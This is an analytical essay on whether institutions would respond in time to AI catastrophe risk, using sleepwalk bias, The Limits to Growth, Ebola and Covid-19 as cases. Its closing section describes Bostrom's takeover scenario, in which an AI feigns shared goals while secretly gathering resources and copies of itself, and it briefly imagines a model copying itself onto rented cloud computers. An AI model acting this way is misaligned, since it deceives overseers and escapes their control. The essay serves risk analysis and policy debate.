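# Would societies react in time? Government, rivals and public response in arguments about AI catastrophe

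## The dispute: scenarios, forecasts and warnings

Some researchers, company leaders and officials believe that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone or permanently end human control of the future. Their arguments mostly concern transformative AI, which would change the economy and the distribution of power at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and superintelligence, which would outperform the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Many of them fear misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend. Others worry more about the people who would own such systems. Both groups usually describe a sequence of events in which a developer builds a powerful system, something goes wrong, the harm spreads, and nobody manages to stop it.

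Critics argue that long before a catastrophe scenario had played out, governments would legislate, courts would issue orders, competitors and rival states would push back, and the public would protest. Institutional reaction here means action that any of these groups takes because a danger has become visible. People on both sides tend to confuse the factual question of whether institutions can govern transformative AI by reacting to dangers as they appear with the methodological question of whether arguments for catastrophe go wrong by holding everyone else's behaviour fixed while the AI changes. An argument can neglect the reaction and still reach a true conclusion, because the reaction might fail.

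Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, was optimistic that societies would react in time when he was interviewed in June 2025 on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Sundar Pichai*). He said that if p(doom), slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity, is really high, then at some point "all of humanity is aligned" in preventing it. He called this a "self-modulating" aspect of the risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, replied to him in *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book on superintelligence. They write that they often met policymakers in Washington who thought the companies had their AIs under control, and regularly met people in the industry who said that regulation would fix the problem. If each group is waiting for the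 other, neither will start the response Pichai expects.

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes this complaint about method in detail in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of accounts in which people gradually lose their influence to AI. He finds that in these accounts each harm feeds the next and nothing counteracts them. He cites a model of self-improving AI by Ishizaki and Sugiyama (2025) whose stated assumptions include "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources. Yet English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and screenwriters have already struck over the use of AI. Jedlička argues that the accounts should include more possible courses of events, some of them violent, but he does not conclude that people will win such fights. He grants that a suppressed revolt can strengthen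 the order it attacked, and that societies' past success in correcting themselves may be survivorship bias, since only the survivors are around to study it.

### One sentence, three meanings

Much of the dispute comes from statements that look alike but need different evidence. A scenario describes one way events could unfold from stated assumptions and does not in itself indicate how likely that is. A forecast gives the likelihood of an outcome, allowing for everything people may do about it. A warning describes what will happen if nobody acts.

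Climate scientists have had to distinguish scenarios from forecasts for decades. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, defined the difference in its *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007). Forecasts indicate the outcomes that seem most likely, while scenarios are alternative images "without ascribed likelihoods". The IPCC (2014) defines a baseline scenario as one with no climate measures beyond those that governments have already adopted or planned, and calls it a counterfactual constructed to show where emissions would go without further effort. Researchers then compare it with scenarios in which governments do act. The panel's fifth assessment covered 900 of those, according to the IPCC's *Mitigation scenarios relevant for policymaking*.

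A story about AI in which nobody pushes back is fine as a baseline, but it is a mistake to read it as a forecast, and ordinary English makes that mistake easy. Someone who says "AI will kill us" may mean that there is a coherent way for it to happen (a scenario), that it will happen unless governments stop the research (a warning), or that it will happen even though governments will try to stop it (a forecast). The same speaker may shift between these meanings in one conversation. A scenario only has to be coherent. A warning needs an argument about what the AI would do unopposed. A forecast needs that argument and another about what governments, companies and voters will do and whether it will work. "But governments would step in" is therefore a fair objection to the forecast but not to the warning, which was probably made in the hope that they would.

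Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), contains both a warning and a scenario, which are easy to confuse. Its central claim, which Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, quotes in full, is a conditional warning that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding. Yudkowsky and Soares add that "the situation is not hopeless" and that people can still prevent this outcome. The middle part of the book tells a story of how a superintelligent AI might destroy humanity, which The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* rightly presents as one possible scenario. Neither the warning nor the story establishes how likely the catastrophe is once all reactions are taken into account.

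In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) include the missing argument as a separate stage in a chain leading to catastrophe: a hazardous process involving AI, effects in the real world, spread on a large scale, "failure of effective intervention", a catastrophe for civilization, failure to preserve or recover what matters, and finally extinction or another permanent loss. They insist that each step from one stage to the next needs its own evidence, and that support for one step does not carry over to the rest. By this standard, a demonstration that an AI can deceive its makers is evidence about the early part of the chain, and the failure of intervention still has to be argued separately.

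### Schubert's sleepwalk bias

The best-known argument that people get this step wrong is only partly about AI. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), a short post on a discussion forum, the philosopher Stefan Schubert observed that people who predict the future often underestimate how much others will do to avoid a bad outcome. He called this habit of assuming that people will sleepwalk into disaster "sleepwalk bias". His examples were Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to avert a bloody revolution, predictions of environmental disaster and exhausted resources, and Y2K, the fear that computers storing years as two digits would fail when 1999 became 2000. Schubert thought that in most or all of these cases a catastrophe could have happened if people had not worked hard to prevent it, but that people often do work hard when pressed. Matthew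 Barnett, an AI researcher, later used the name "inattentive humanity" for the assumption that society will ignore AI risk until it is too late.

Schubert saw two main causes. The first is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will change it. The second is that people mix predictions, by which he meant what they would bet on, with warnings, so the resulting "prediction-warnings" are too gloomy when treated as bets.

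He also suspected that the slide is useful. Everyone expects people to act against a looming disaster, so "there will be a disaster if no one acts" does not frighten anybody much. A flat prediction of disaster, all things considered, is far more effective, and if it prompts enough action, it turns out to be false. The sociologist Robert Merton had described the "self-defeating prediction" in 1936. Econlib, an economics reference site, illustrates the idea with the twentieth-century warnings of mass starvation, which helped spur the farming advances that made starvation unlikely.

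In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy considers the same problem from the position of the person giving the alarm. He writes that someone who announces a catastrophe in order to avert it claims to know only what the future would have been without prevention, not what it will be. Radio traffic reports work this way, since they tell drivers where the jam is partly to keep them out of it. But Dupuy doubts that such conditional knowledge moves anyone. He retells a parable by Günther Anders in which Noah, tired of being ignored, dresses in mourning for the people who will drown tomorrow and speaks of the flood as something already past. That evening a carpenter comes to help with the ark, "so that it may become false." A prophet who succeeds loses his reputation, since the flood never comes. Dupuy defends such alarmists by quoting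 Hans Jonas, who wrote that "to have been wrong may have been their merit."

*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, an essay on the newsletter Unfolding Atlas, argues that publishing a forecast can change the risk it describes. It recommends conditional predictions, with one probability if society responds and another if it does not. A reader of the essay pointed out that there is usually also an unconditional forecast that stays accurate after people react to it. Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe has an 80% chance without a response and a 20% chance with one, and that the chance of a response equals whatever probability *p* the forecaster publishes. The true risk is then 0.8 − 0.6*p*. Publishing 80% lowers the risk to 32%, and publishing 20% lets it rise to 68%, so both forecasts are wrong. Publishing 50% leaves the risk at 50%, so that forecast is accurate.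 At least one accurate forecast exists whenever the true probability changes smoothly with the published one, so the public's reaction does not excuse a bad forecast. However, an activist has a motive to exaggerate, because publishing 80% results in a lower risk than publishing the accurate 50%, at least until the audience learns to discount the number.

After the event, it is hard to tell which kind of mistake occurred. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on prediction markets, gives the example of a market that puts 85% on one outcome before the other happens. The traders may have misjudged, or their price may have alarmed the side expected to lose into acting, and telling these apart requires a counterfactual that nobody can observe. Y2K presents the same problem. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* for the Guardian, lists it with Malthus's famine among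 predictions of catastrophe that proved wrong, while Schubert lists it among disasters that people averted. The absence of disaster fits both accounts, but evidence about what engineers repaired, and what happened to systems that nobody repaired, could help decide between them. One of Schubert's readers objected that Malthus had predicted famine only if population grew without limit. If so, his was another warning that later generations treated as a failed forecast.

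Other readers offered opposing cases. The crisis before the First World War lasted more than a month, and diplomats still failed to prevent the war. The *Titanic* took over two and a half hours to sink, and the crew did not fill the lifeboats. Before the 2008 financial crisis, traders trusted the monetary authorities to have the system under control. Schubert replied that he had never denied that sleepwalking happens, only claimed that people on average overestimate how often it does. Showing the reverse bias would require cases where observers wrongly expected action, and the 2008 example looks like one. As another reader said, a fair test would score a representative sample of old predictions. Neither side had such a sample, and Schubert's evidence is a handful of cases he remembered.

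What he did with the counterexamples is perhaps the most useful part of the post. In an addition of April 2016 he listed the conditions under which sleepwalking is more likely:

- The catastrophe arrives too fast for anyone to react.
- It is unclear whether it will happen, or the relevant people cannot easily observe it coming.
- People can see it, but it is not vivid enough, especially to voters, to displace more immediate concerns.
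- Conflict gets in the way, or each party would like the others to pay.
- The problem turns out to be technically harder than people first thought.

He listed the financial crisis and, "possibly", artificial general intelligence among the dangers that are hard to observe. He guessed that people don't distinguish enough between dangers that societies tend to sleepwalk into and dangers that they don't, so that they sometimes expect too little sleepwalking and more often too much. He advised people to model the amount of sleepwalking separately for each risk.

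Schubert distanced himself from the cartoonist Scott Adams's proposed law that whenever humanity can see a slow-moving disaster coming, it finds a way to avoid it. He argued that if the people who worry about human extinction share sleepwalk bias, that is one reason to be somewhat less worried, but there may be stronger reasons to be more worried. Those people have also thought about the risk for a long time and may have corrected for the bias, or overcorrected. He also saw a danger in drawing comfort from the idea: "If pessimistic predictions may be self-defeating, so may optimistic predictions." For example, if the public believes Pichai, it has less reason to do what he expects of it.

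### Putting the response into the probability

A forecast that allows for reaction has to weigh two futures:

P(catastrophe) = P(no adequate response) × P(catastrophe | no response) + P(response) × P(catastrophe | response)

The vertical bar means "given". Someone with severe sleepwalk bias sets the chance of a response to zero, which makes the second half of the formula zero. Someone with the opposite bias sets it near one and assumes that a response always works. Neither extreme is likely, but using the average rate at which societies respond to dangers in general is also a mistake, for a less obvious reason.

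Suppose the danger from AI will either be visible as it grows or stay hidden until late.

| | Visible danger | Hidden danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the world is like this | 70% | 30% |
| Chance of an adequate response | 90% | 10% |
| Risk of catastrophe without a response | 20% | 80% |
| Risk of catastrophe with a response | 5% | 20% |

In the visible case the risk is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 5%, or 6.5%. In the hidden case it is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20%, or 74%. Weighting these by 70% and 30% gives a true overall risk of about 27%.

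On average, the chance of a response is 66%, the risk without one is 38%, and the risk with one is 9.5%. Combining these averages gives 0.34 × 38% + 0.66 × 9.5%, or about 19%, which is almost eight points too low. The formula needs the risk in the worlds where no response comes, not the 38% average across all worlds. Those are mostly hidden-danger worlds, and the risk across them is 68%. (The shortfall equals the covariance between the chance of a response and the amount of risk a response would remove, with the sign reversed.) The true risk in this example is about 27%. Ignoring the response gives 38%, about 11 points too high, so a critic of that approach who relies on averages is wrong by nearly as much.

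The case where the danger is hidden accounts for 22 of the 27 points of risk. Making a response certain where the danger is visible would remove about one point, while raising the chance of a response from 10% to 50% where it is hidden would remove about seven.

All this depends on societies responding least often where the danger is greatest. Pichai, in calling the risk "self-modulating", in effect claims the opposite, that greater danger draws a stronger reaction. If the two response rates in the table were swapped, the figures would support him: the true risk would be 21%, and the averages would overstate it at 28%. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how easy the worst dangers from AI would be to notice. An AI that could hide its aims would be hard to notice. In the extreme case of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate everyone else even if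 they combined, a prompt and unanimous response could still fail. Reactions can also fail together. Sienicki and Sienicki note that the institutions and infrastructure that prevent a catastrophe may be the same ones a society needs to recover from it.

### What to ask of each case

Estimating these numbers takes more than general confidence in institutions or distrust of them. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) suggests imagining that an unreleased AI model copies itself today onto rented cloud computers, then asking who would detect it, which agency would be responsible for the problem, and what legal powers anyone would have to stop it. Similar questions apply to past alarms, imagined takeovers and recent official responses.

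- Who must notice the danger, and what can they see of it? A laboratory's own staff may know months before a regulator does.
- How long do they have? *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that many social processes are slow and that nobody can speed them up at will, while a race between developers rewards the secrecy that keeps the public from deliberating at all.
- What means do they hold, in law, money, expertise or force?
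- Who bears the cost of acting? Jedlička can imagine workers, suppliers and investors whose livelihoods depend on AI forming a bloc in its defence, and a state that restrains its own companies may be handing the lead to a rival.
- Does the response remove the danger? Pandemic influenza stood at the top of Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the preparations still did not allow for a virus that people could spread without symptoms.

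## Three earlier alarms: The Limits to Growth, Ebola and Covid-19

In 1972, researchers were already arguing about whether a computer model of the world left out how societies would react. The Club of Rome, an informal association of industrialists, scientists and officials, had asked a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to study where economic growth was leading. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) concluded that if present trends continued unchanged, growth would stop within a hundred years, most probably with a sudden fall in population and industry. The book sold 10 million copies, according to American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament*.

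### How the model collapsed

The MIT model, World3, tracks population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources from 1900 to 2100. Some of its feedback loops drive growth, as factories build more factories and a larger population has more children. Others restrain growth, as hunger and pollution raise the death rate and poorer ores make industry less efficient. Such a system can level off smoothly, but in World3 population and industry collapse because the restraints act late. A pollutant may take 20 years to make anyone ill, and a population can keep growing for up to 70 years after couples start having fewer than two children on average. Meadows and colleagues compared the problem to driving blindfolded on a passenger's instructions, which is safe only at low speed.

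For its "standard run", *The Limits to Growth* assumed no great change in human values or in the way the world economy had worked over the previous century. In this run, industry grows until it has used up much of its resource base, and the remaining ore costs more and more to extract. Turner (2008), in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, reports that mining takes 5% of industrial capital until nearly half the resources are gone, but 60% once only a quarter are left. Eventually investment can't replace worn-out machinery. Farming declines too, because it depends on industry for fertiliser, pesticides and energy. Population keeps rising for a while, then falls when hunger and lack of medical care push up the death rate.

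The team then gave the model better technology, usually starting in 1975.

| Change to the standard run | What ended growth |
| --- | --- |
| None | Shortage of resources |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Twice the resources, and recycling that cuts the need for new ones to a quarter | Pollution |
| The same, with pollution per unit of output cut to a quarter | Shortage of food |
| The same, with farm yields doubled | Pollution |
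| Perfect voluntary birth control in place of the doubled yields | Shortage of food, about 20 years later |
| Both the doubled yields and the birth control | Eroded land, depleted resources and pollution together |

Each improvement let growth continue until it reached another limit, and every run collapsed before 2100. The model stabilized only when the team also stopped population and capital from growing, which was the policy they recommended.

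### What the Sussex critics changed

In *Models of Doom* (1973), thirteen researchers at the University of Sussex accepted that physical limits exist but objected to how World3 treated adaptation. *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity* (MacNeil, 2025) quotes Marie Jahoda, who chaired the Sussex project, on the "purposeful adaptive processes" missing from the model. She thought a model of the world should show people constantly adjusting through politics, business and engineering. Her colleagues added continuing technical progress to the parts of the model that had none. According to the economist Christopher Freeman, this had the effect of "indefinitely postponing the catastrophes". The limits to farm output, for example, moved beyond the end of the simulated period.

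Simple arithmetic shows why the change made so much difference. Suppose industry grows by 4% a year. If engineers make a single cut in pollution per unit of output, to a quarter of its original level, total pollution returns to its starting level after 35 years and reaches four times that level after 71. If they instead cut pollution per unit by 3% every year, total pollution takes about 158 years to quadruple. With a cut of just under 4% a year, it never rises. The result depends almost entirely on whether technology improves once or every year, and on the rate of improvement, which nobody can know in advance.

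The MIT team replied that if you put "exponential technologies" into a model, you will find that exponential growth can continue. They regarded technology as "socially determined, discontinuous, infinitely varied, and delayed", and they objected to treating it as free. Their model, World3, already included medicine, birth control, better farming and the substitution of one resource for another. Recycling and pollution control took effect only if the user switched them on at a chosen date. MacNeil, who is openly hostile to the Sussex side, accuses it of "toxic positivity" and points out that it considered a breakthrough in fusion power within 30 years a reasonable expectation.

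Meadows and colleagues assumed that people would keep the attitudes to family size and consumption that they had formed while the economy was growing. They acknowledged that people would revise these attitudes greatly once incomes fell, but found it difficult to imagine how, so they did not model the change. They stressed that "none of these computer outputs is a prediction", and that the model was valid only up to the point where growth ends and collapse begins.

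This is a good defence against the charge of bad forecasting, but it is also a large concession, because the collapse, the best-remembered part, lies outside the range in which the modellers trusted their model. They also invited the misreading, because their first numbered conclusion called an uncontrollable decline "the most probable result", and readers easily missed the condition that came before it. *Limits to Growth Revisited* (Hecox, 1976) describes how the organisation that published the book hired a public relations firm, and how the popular press concentrated on the predictions of collapse.

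Hecox agreed that the model contained no process of social adaptation, which many critics considered its most important gap. But he also faulted the critics for not explaining why they ignored the time that societies take to recognise a problem. Meadows and colleagues had a real argument here, one that doesn't depend on their figures for copper or oil. They wrote that political institutions change slowly, and almost always in response to a need rather than ahead of it. If damage appears 20 years after its cause, a society that acts at the first sign of damage acts 20 years late. Anyone who answers that people will adapt has to show that people can see the problem early enough.

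Jahoda worried that *The Limits to Growth* might paralyse the decision-makers whose actions could prove its curves wrong, and that her own team's book rebutting it might encourage complacency.

### Fifty years of data

Turner compared figures for 1970 to 2000 with three of the original runs: the standard run, the run with every technology switched on, and a "stabilized world" in which people also limit growth deliberately. The standard run fitted best overall. In 2000, food per person was within about 5% of that run's figure, and industrial output per person was within 15%. The other two runs had much more food per person than the world produced. Population also matched the standard run well, partly because births and deaths had both fallen faster than in the model and the errors cancelled. MacNeil finds that another of the book's projections reached 7 billion people about eight years too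 early.

Turner also rebutted a popular objection, which even the United Nations Environment Programme had repeated, that the book predicted collapse by 2000. In the standard run, growth continues into the early decades of the twenty-first century. His comparison can't confirm the later collapse, because it covers only years in which the standard run was still growing, and many models that never collapse would also have matched the data for those years. The comparison does suggest that by 2000 the world had adopted neither the technical programme nor the social one on anything like the scale the team had tested.

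According to the environmental site Resilience, industrial output in the standard run starts to decline in the mid-2020s and population in the mid-2030s. The site reports that later comparisons by Turner and by Gaya Herrington still found a good fit, and that another group has since recalibrated the model. Comparing the projected declines with actual data would be more telling, but this is only now becoming possible. Turner extended the trends in births and deaths and thought population might level off around 2030, give or take a decade, at a higher peak than in the standard run.

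### Ebola: 1.4 million cases, or 28,600

Meadows and colleagues refused to say when the collapse they warned of would happen. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a warning in September 2014 that is easier to check because it gave a date and a number. Ebola, a virus that spreads through the body fluids of the sick and the dead, had been infecting people in West Africa for months. Meltzer and colleagues at the CDC, in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (2014), estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have 1.4 million cases by 20 January 2015 without further intervention or changes in behaviour. The whole epidemic, which lasted into 2016, produced about 28,600 recorded cases.

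Their model was a spreadsheet that divided patients into three groups. Some were in hospitals or Ebola treatment units. Some were at home or elsewhere in the community, but with enough precautions, including safe burial, to keep transmission low. The rest were at home without effective isolation. Only patients in this last group infected more than one other person on average, so the epidemic grew or shrank depending on how many patients were in it. The team fitted the model to case counts up to late August, when cases were doubling every 15 to 20 days in Liberia and every 30 to 40 days in Sierra Leone, and then ran it forward as if those conditions would continue.

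The result was about 8,000 reported cases by the end of September and 550,000 by 20 January, or six doublings in sixteen weeks. Meltzer and colleagues multiplied the 550,000 by 2.5 to get the 1.4 million, because they estimated that health workers were recording only two cases in five.

The same paper estimated that the epidemic would shrink and eventually end if about 70% of patients were in treatment units or otherwise safely isolated, but that each month of delay in reaching that level would roughly triple the number of new daily cases at the peak. When the figures came out, the CDC's director, Tom Frieden, said he did not expect the worst of them to come true. The CDC published the baseline figure of 1.4 million to persuade people to act to prevent it.

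Comparing 1.4 million with 28,600 exaggerates the error, because the projection was corrected for unreported cases and the count was not. The count also covers a longer period and includes Guinea, which the projection left out. By 20 January 2015, Liberia and Sierra Leone had reported about 19,000 cases between them, against an uncorrected projection of 550,000. On this basis the projection was still about 29 times too high, rather than 49 times.

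In *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers* (2015), two CDC researchers, Washington and Meltzer, tried to measure how much of the shortfall in Ebola cases was due to the response. The model had projected about 23,000 reported cases in Liberia by 31 October 2014, and there were 6,525. They calculated that treatment units, community care centres and similar precautions had prevented about 9,100 cases since late September. That is roughly 55% of the shortfall, which leaves the other 45% to changes in behaviour that they did not count and to errors in the model. The 55% is also uncertain, because they used the same model to estimate how many cases there would have been without these measures. If the model projected growth that was too fast, their estimate of cases prevented was too high.

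Kucharski and colleagues used a different model in *Measuring the impact of Ebola control measures in Sierra Leone* (2015) and estimated that extra treatment beds had prevented about 57,000 cases in the country by early February 2015, including unreported ones. They also estimated that opening the beds a month earlier would have prevented another 12,500. The response therefore probably had a large effect, though this estimate covers only one country and one kind of intervention.

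Other researchers focused on the modelling. King and colleagues, in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens* (2015), criticised forecasters for fitting smooth curves to cumulative totals. Each day's total contains every earlier case, so one chance surge raises all the later points, and the fit looks much more certain than it is. Chowell and colleagues (2015) found that cases in many districts had grown more slowly than exponentially, even while the regional totals looked exponential. An epidemic can slow down in one place after another as people start to avoid the sick, before governments have done much. A projection that extends the early growth rate for sixteen weeks misses this slowdown.

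There is no agreement on how to divide the credit for containing the Ebola outbreak, but the official response was in some ways less impressive than the local one. The outbreak came to light in March 2014, and the World Health Organization declared an international emergency in August. President Obama announced on 16 September that he would send up to 3,000 troops. New cases in Liberia were already falling in October, before most of the American clinics opened. The New York Times reported the following April that the eleven treatment units built by the US military had treated a total of 28 Ebola patients, and that nine of the units had treated none. Liberians who isolated the sick and gave up traditional burials, together with the health workers already there, probably did more to contain the outbreak.

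People could respond very late to Ebola and still succeed, because each precaution worked immediately and needed nobody else's agreement. Doctors had also known the disease since 1976, its victims were obviously ill, and everyone involved in the response knew that isolation and safe burial would stop it.

### Covid-19 as a warning shot

Many people who expect governments to control AI think they will begin after a warning shot, a harmful but survivable event that reveals a larger danger. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2022), argued that the Covid-19 pandemic had just tested this idea and that the result was discouraging.

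Soares's test case was gain-of-function research, in which virologists make a virus more transmissible or more dangerous in order to study it. In early 2021 he had urged effective altruists, members of a movement that funds much of the work on AI risk, to treat pandemic policy as practice for AI. He thought stopping the riskiest experiments should have been easy. A pandemic had just killed millions of people, whether or not it came from a laboratory. Public money paid for much of the research, and he described the interest behind it as "half-a-dozen researchers thinking it's cool and might be helpful". Yet in October 2022 governments were still paying for the experiments and neglecting vaccines. AI is a harder problem because it has enormous commercial forces behind it and the case for catastrophe is much more abstract. Soares concluded that if governments couldn't manage the easy problem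 after a real disaster, they would not manage the hard one after an AI accident.

He considered two reasons why AI might go better. The first was that AI might need only small and imprecise interventions, which he found hard to believe. The second was that sensible advisers were perhaps still too junior in 2021 and would have more influence later. He had some sympathy with the second, but said that anyone relying on it must explain why those advisers would be so much more effective in 2041.

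Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that a government can be good at one task and bad at an easier one, so Covid is one example, not overwhelming evidence. He suggested keeping perhaps a 10% hope. Another commenter said governments had largely managed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, a harder problem because many states had strong reasons to want them. But the United States and the Soviet Union also had strong reasons to stop those states, and the power to do it. A third commenter insisted that failure at an easy task must be some evidence of failure at a hard one.

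Both points are right and compatible. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that governments would handle an AI accident well. Suppose also that governments capable of that would still have bungled virus research half the time, and incapable ones 90% of the time. Seeing governments bungle it should then lower the estimate from 50% to about 36%. These numbers are invented, but lowering the estimate to something like 5% would require believing that capable governments almost never fail at easier tasks, and the history of government gives little reason to believe that.

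Another objection was that officials did not see the pandemic as a warning shot about laboratories. Most of them thought the virus had passed naturally from animals to people, so it gave them no particular reason to restrict laboratories. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, answered that governments had also neglected vaccines, which would help against natural viruses. He added that the step from "possibly a lab leak" to "a lab leak" is much shorter than the step from an early AI accident to a misaligned superintelligence. Oliver Habryka expected people to explain away AI accidents too, for instance by saying that one company's chief executive was evil and that nothing was wrong with AI systems in general. A warning shot is useful only if it frightens people and they agree on what caused it.

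Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, both AI safety researchers, thought Soares had the wrong audience in mind. Hubinger mainly hoped a warning shot would change the behaviour of AI laboratories that already took the risk seriously. Shah expected it to bring more alignment research and make it easier to persuade companies to adopt particular safety techniques. A few laboratories can act faster than a legislature, and the AI incidents of 2026 have since given them warning shots. But Shah agreed that a warning shot is unlikely to replace a technical solution. A laboratory that slows down alone may also lose its place to one that doesn't.

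Two commenters estimated the chance that a warning shot will happen and lead to catastrophe being averted. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, gave a 75% chance that at least one warning shot happens, 50% that people working on alignment have a good plan ready for it, 35% that they have enough influence to get the plan carried out, and 5% that the plan then makes the difference between doom and a flourishing future. The product is about 0.66%. Thomas Larsen put the chance of a warning shot at under 10%, but gave an 80% chance that civilisation would then move resources into safety and a 70% chance that this would be enough. His estimates multiply to under 6%.

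Both called their figures rough. They differ most on the chance of rescue after a warning shot, which Larsen's numbers imply is 56% and Lifland's imply is less than 1%. Most of that difference comes from the last step, which is a judgement about how hard it is to make AI safe and has little to do with politics. Lifland's chain includes only one route to safety, a plan prepared by one small community, so the 0.66% leaves out any useful reaction a government or company might have on its own.

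A reaction can also make the danger worse. Jacob Cannell noted that when physicists convinced Western governments that an atomic bomb was feasible, the governments built one rather than coordinating on a ban.

### The restrictions of 2025

Soares's example has changed since he wrote. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and in others with inadequate oversight. It also suspended federally funded research of this kind in the United States until officials had written a stricter policy. The order gave them 120 days to do so, and they missed the deadline.

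In *Caring, the problem within*, Wain-Hobson, a virologist who campaigns against these experiments, counts a delay of about 13 years from an earlier alarm. In 2011, Ron Fouchier announced that he had made H5N1 bird flu transmissible through the air between mammals. An American advisory board first refused to recommend publishing the work, but reversed its decision after senior officials at the National Institutes of Health, which had funded the work, defended it in the Washington Post. The government stopped funding some of this research in 2014 but later let the pause lapse, and a 2021 Senate bill to make it permanent stalled. Wain-Hobson says that Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia have not followed the American order.

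So "approximately nothing", Soares's summary of what reformers had achieved by 2022, is no longer accurate for the United States. The rest of his argument largely holds. The order controls one government's money, a later president can revoke it, and it falls far short of the global ban Soares took as his standard. It also came about for reasons that would be hard to plan on. Wain-Hobson calls the president a most unexpected source of progress and mentions the new leadership at the National Institutes of Health. An election had put different people in charge, rather than the advisers Soares discussed slowly gaining seniority.

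The five-year delay between the start of a pandemic and a partial restriction is useful mainly because it shifts the question from whether societies will respond to whether they will respond in time. Suppose the chance of a response after a warning shot is the same every year, and half of all responses come within five years. Then only about 24% come within two years and 13% within one. Such a delay is tolerable if dangerous AI develops over decades, but if the decisive stage lasts only a year or two, most responses would come after it has ended. One case cannot establish the rate, and a government whose leaders felt personally threatened might move much faster.

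### Are some things easier to ban?

Kaj Sotala remembered the researcher Anders Sandberg summing up his work on past bans as "things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants to have ...". The quotation is second-hand, but the examples fit it. Chemical weapons had proved not very effective in modern war, hardly anyone was demanding human cloning, and industry could replace CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer. Wain-Hobson gives a newer example, mirror life, meaning hypothetical bacteria built from mirror images of normal biological molecules. The scientists closest to the work openly warned against it, and he notes that its economic advantages are unclear.

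Gain-of-function research fits less well. By Soares's own account, almost nobody wanted it, and it still took years to restrict. There was no harm that everyone could see and trace to the research.

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs from spray cans and refrigerators would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, had dropped its opposition to international limits in 1986. Cheap substitutes helped a great deal, but they were partly a result of governments' response, so the problem looked harder beforehand than it does now. The 1987 treaty only required countries to halve their use of CFCs, and the prospect of stricter limits gave companies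 a reason to develop replacements.

We can also say with some confidence what the treaty prevented. In *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year. In the simulation, two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065.

Millions of organisations, rather than a small group of producers, had to fix the Y2K problem in their own computers. They knew when the problem would occur and how to fix it, and each would suffer if it neglected its own repairs, so they didn't need a treaty. The size of the disaster they averted is much less certain than in the case of ozone. Countries that spent little on repairs, such as Italy, also had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the spending elsewhere was unnecessary, although those countries may have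 relied less on old computers and benefited from software that others had already repaired. Some systems did fail. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of more than 150 pregnant women and gave them wrong results for the risk of Down's syndrome.

AI has one of the three advantages. A few companies build the most capable systems, and as one of Soares's readers pointed out, the supply chain for advanced chips runs through a few countries whose governments could control it. But a great many people want AI, there's no cheap substitute for it, and the harm that matters most may not be visible beforehand.

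Even this comparison relies on a short list of famous successes. Such a list shows what the successes had in common, but not how often alarms with the same features failed. Another reader of Soares observed that it may also miss quiet successes, because people forget the sensible things that governments do. One of Schubert's readers wanted a representative sample, which would also have to include failures such as leaded petrol, which had few producers and a known alternative, alcohol. Workers making the lead additive died in 1924, and the US government held a public conference on it the next year, after which sales resumed. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

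## The sudden takeover scenario

With ozone loss, Ebola and Covid-19, people had some time between the first sign of trouble and the worst of the harm. In the best-known account of an AI catastrophe, they would have almost none, because one AI project overtakes everyone else so quickly that it can dominate the world before anybody responds. Eliezer Yudkowsky developed this account in the 2000s, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom set it out most fully in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

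The online essay *Tracing the steps* describes how Yudkowsky pictured the start of a sudden takeover in 2011, as "a brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a small team writes a program that can improve its own source code. Each improvement makes the program better at finding the next one, until it outcompetes the rest of the world. Yudkowsky called such a jump "foom". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes his definition, in which the jump would take "weeks or hours rather than years or decades" and the resulting AI could quickly produce technology that would take people decades to develop.

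Bostrom's version has four phases:

1. Programmers build a "seed AI", which still depends on them for most of its improvements.
2. The AI becomes better at AI research than its programmers. From then on it improves itself, and its abilities rise steeply.
3. It prepares in secret. If its programmers could still switch it off, it pretends to share their goals while it gathers money, computers and copies of itself.
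4. Once resistance would no longer work, it acts openly.

By the fourth phase the AI has what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage.

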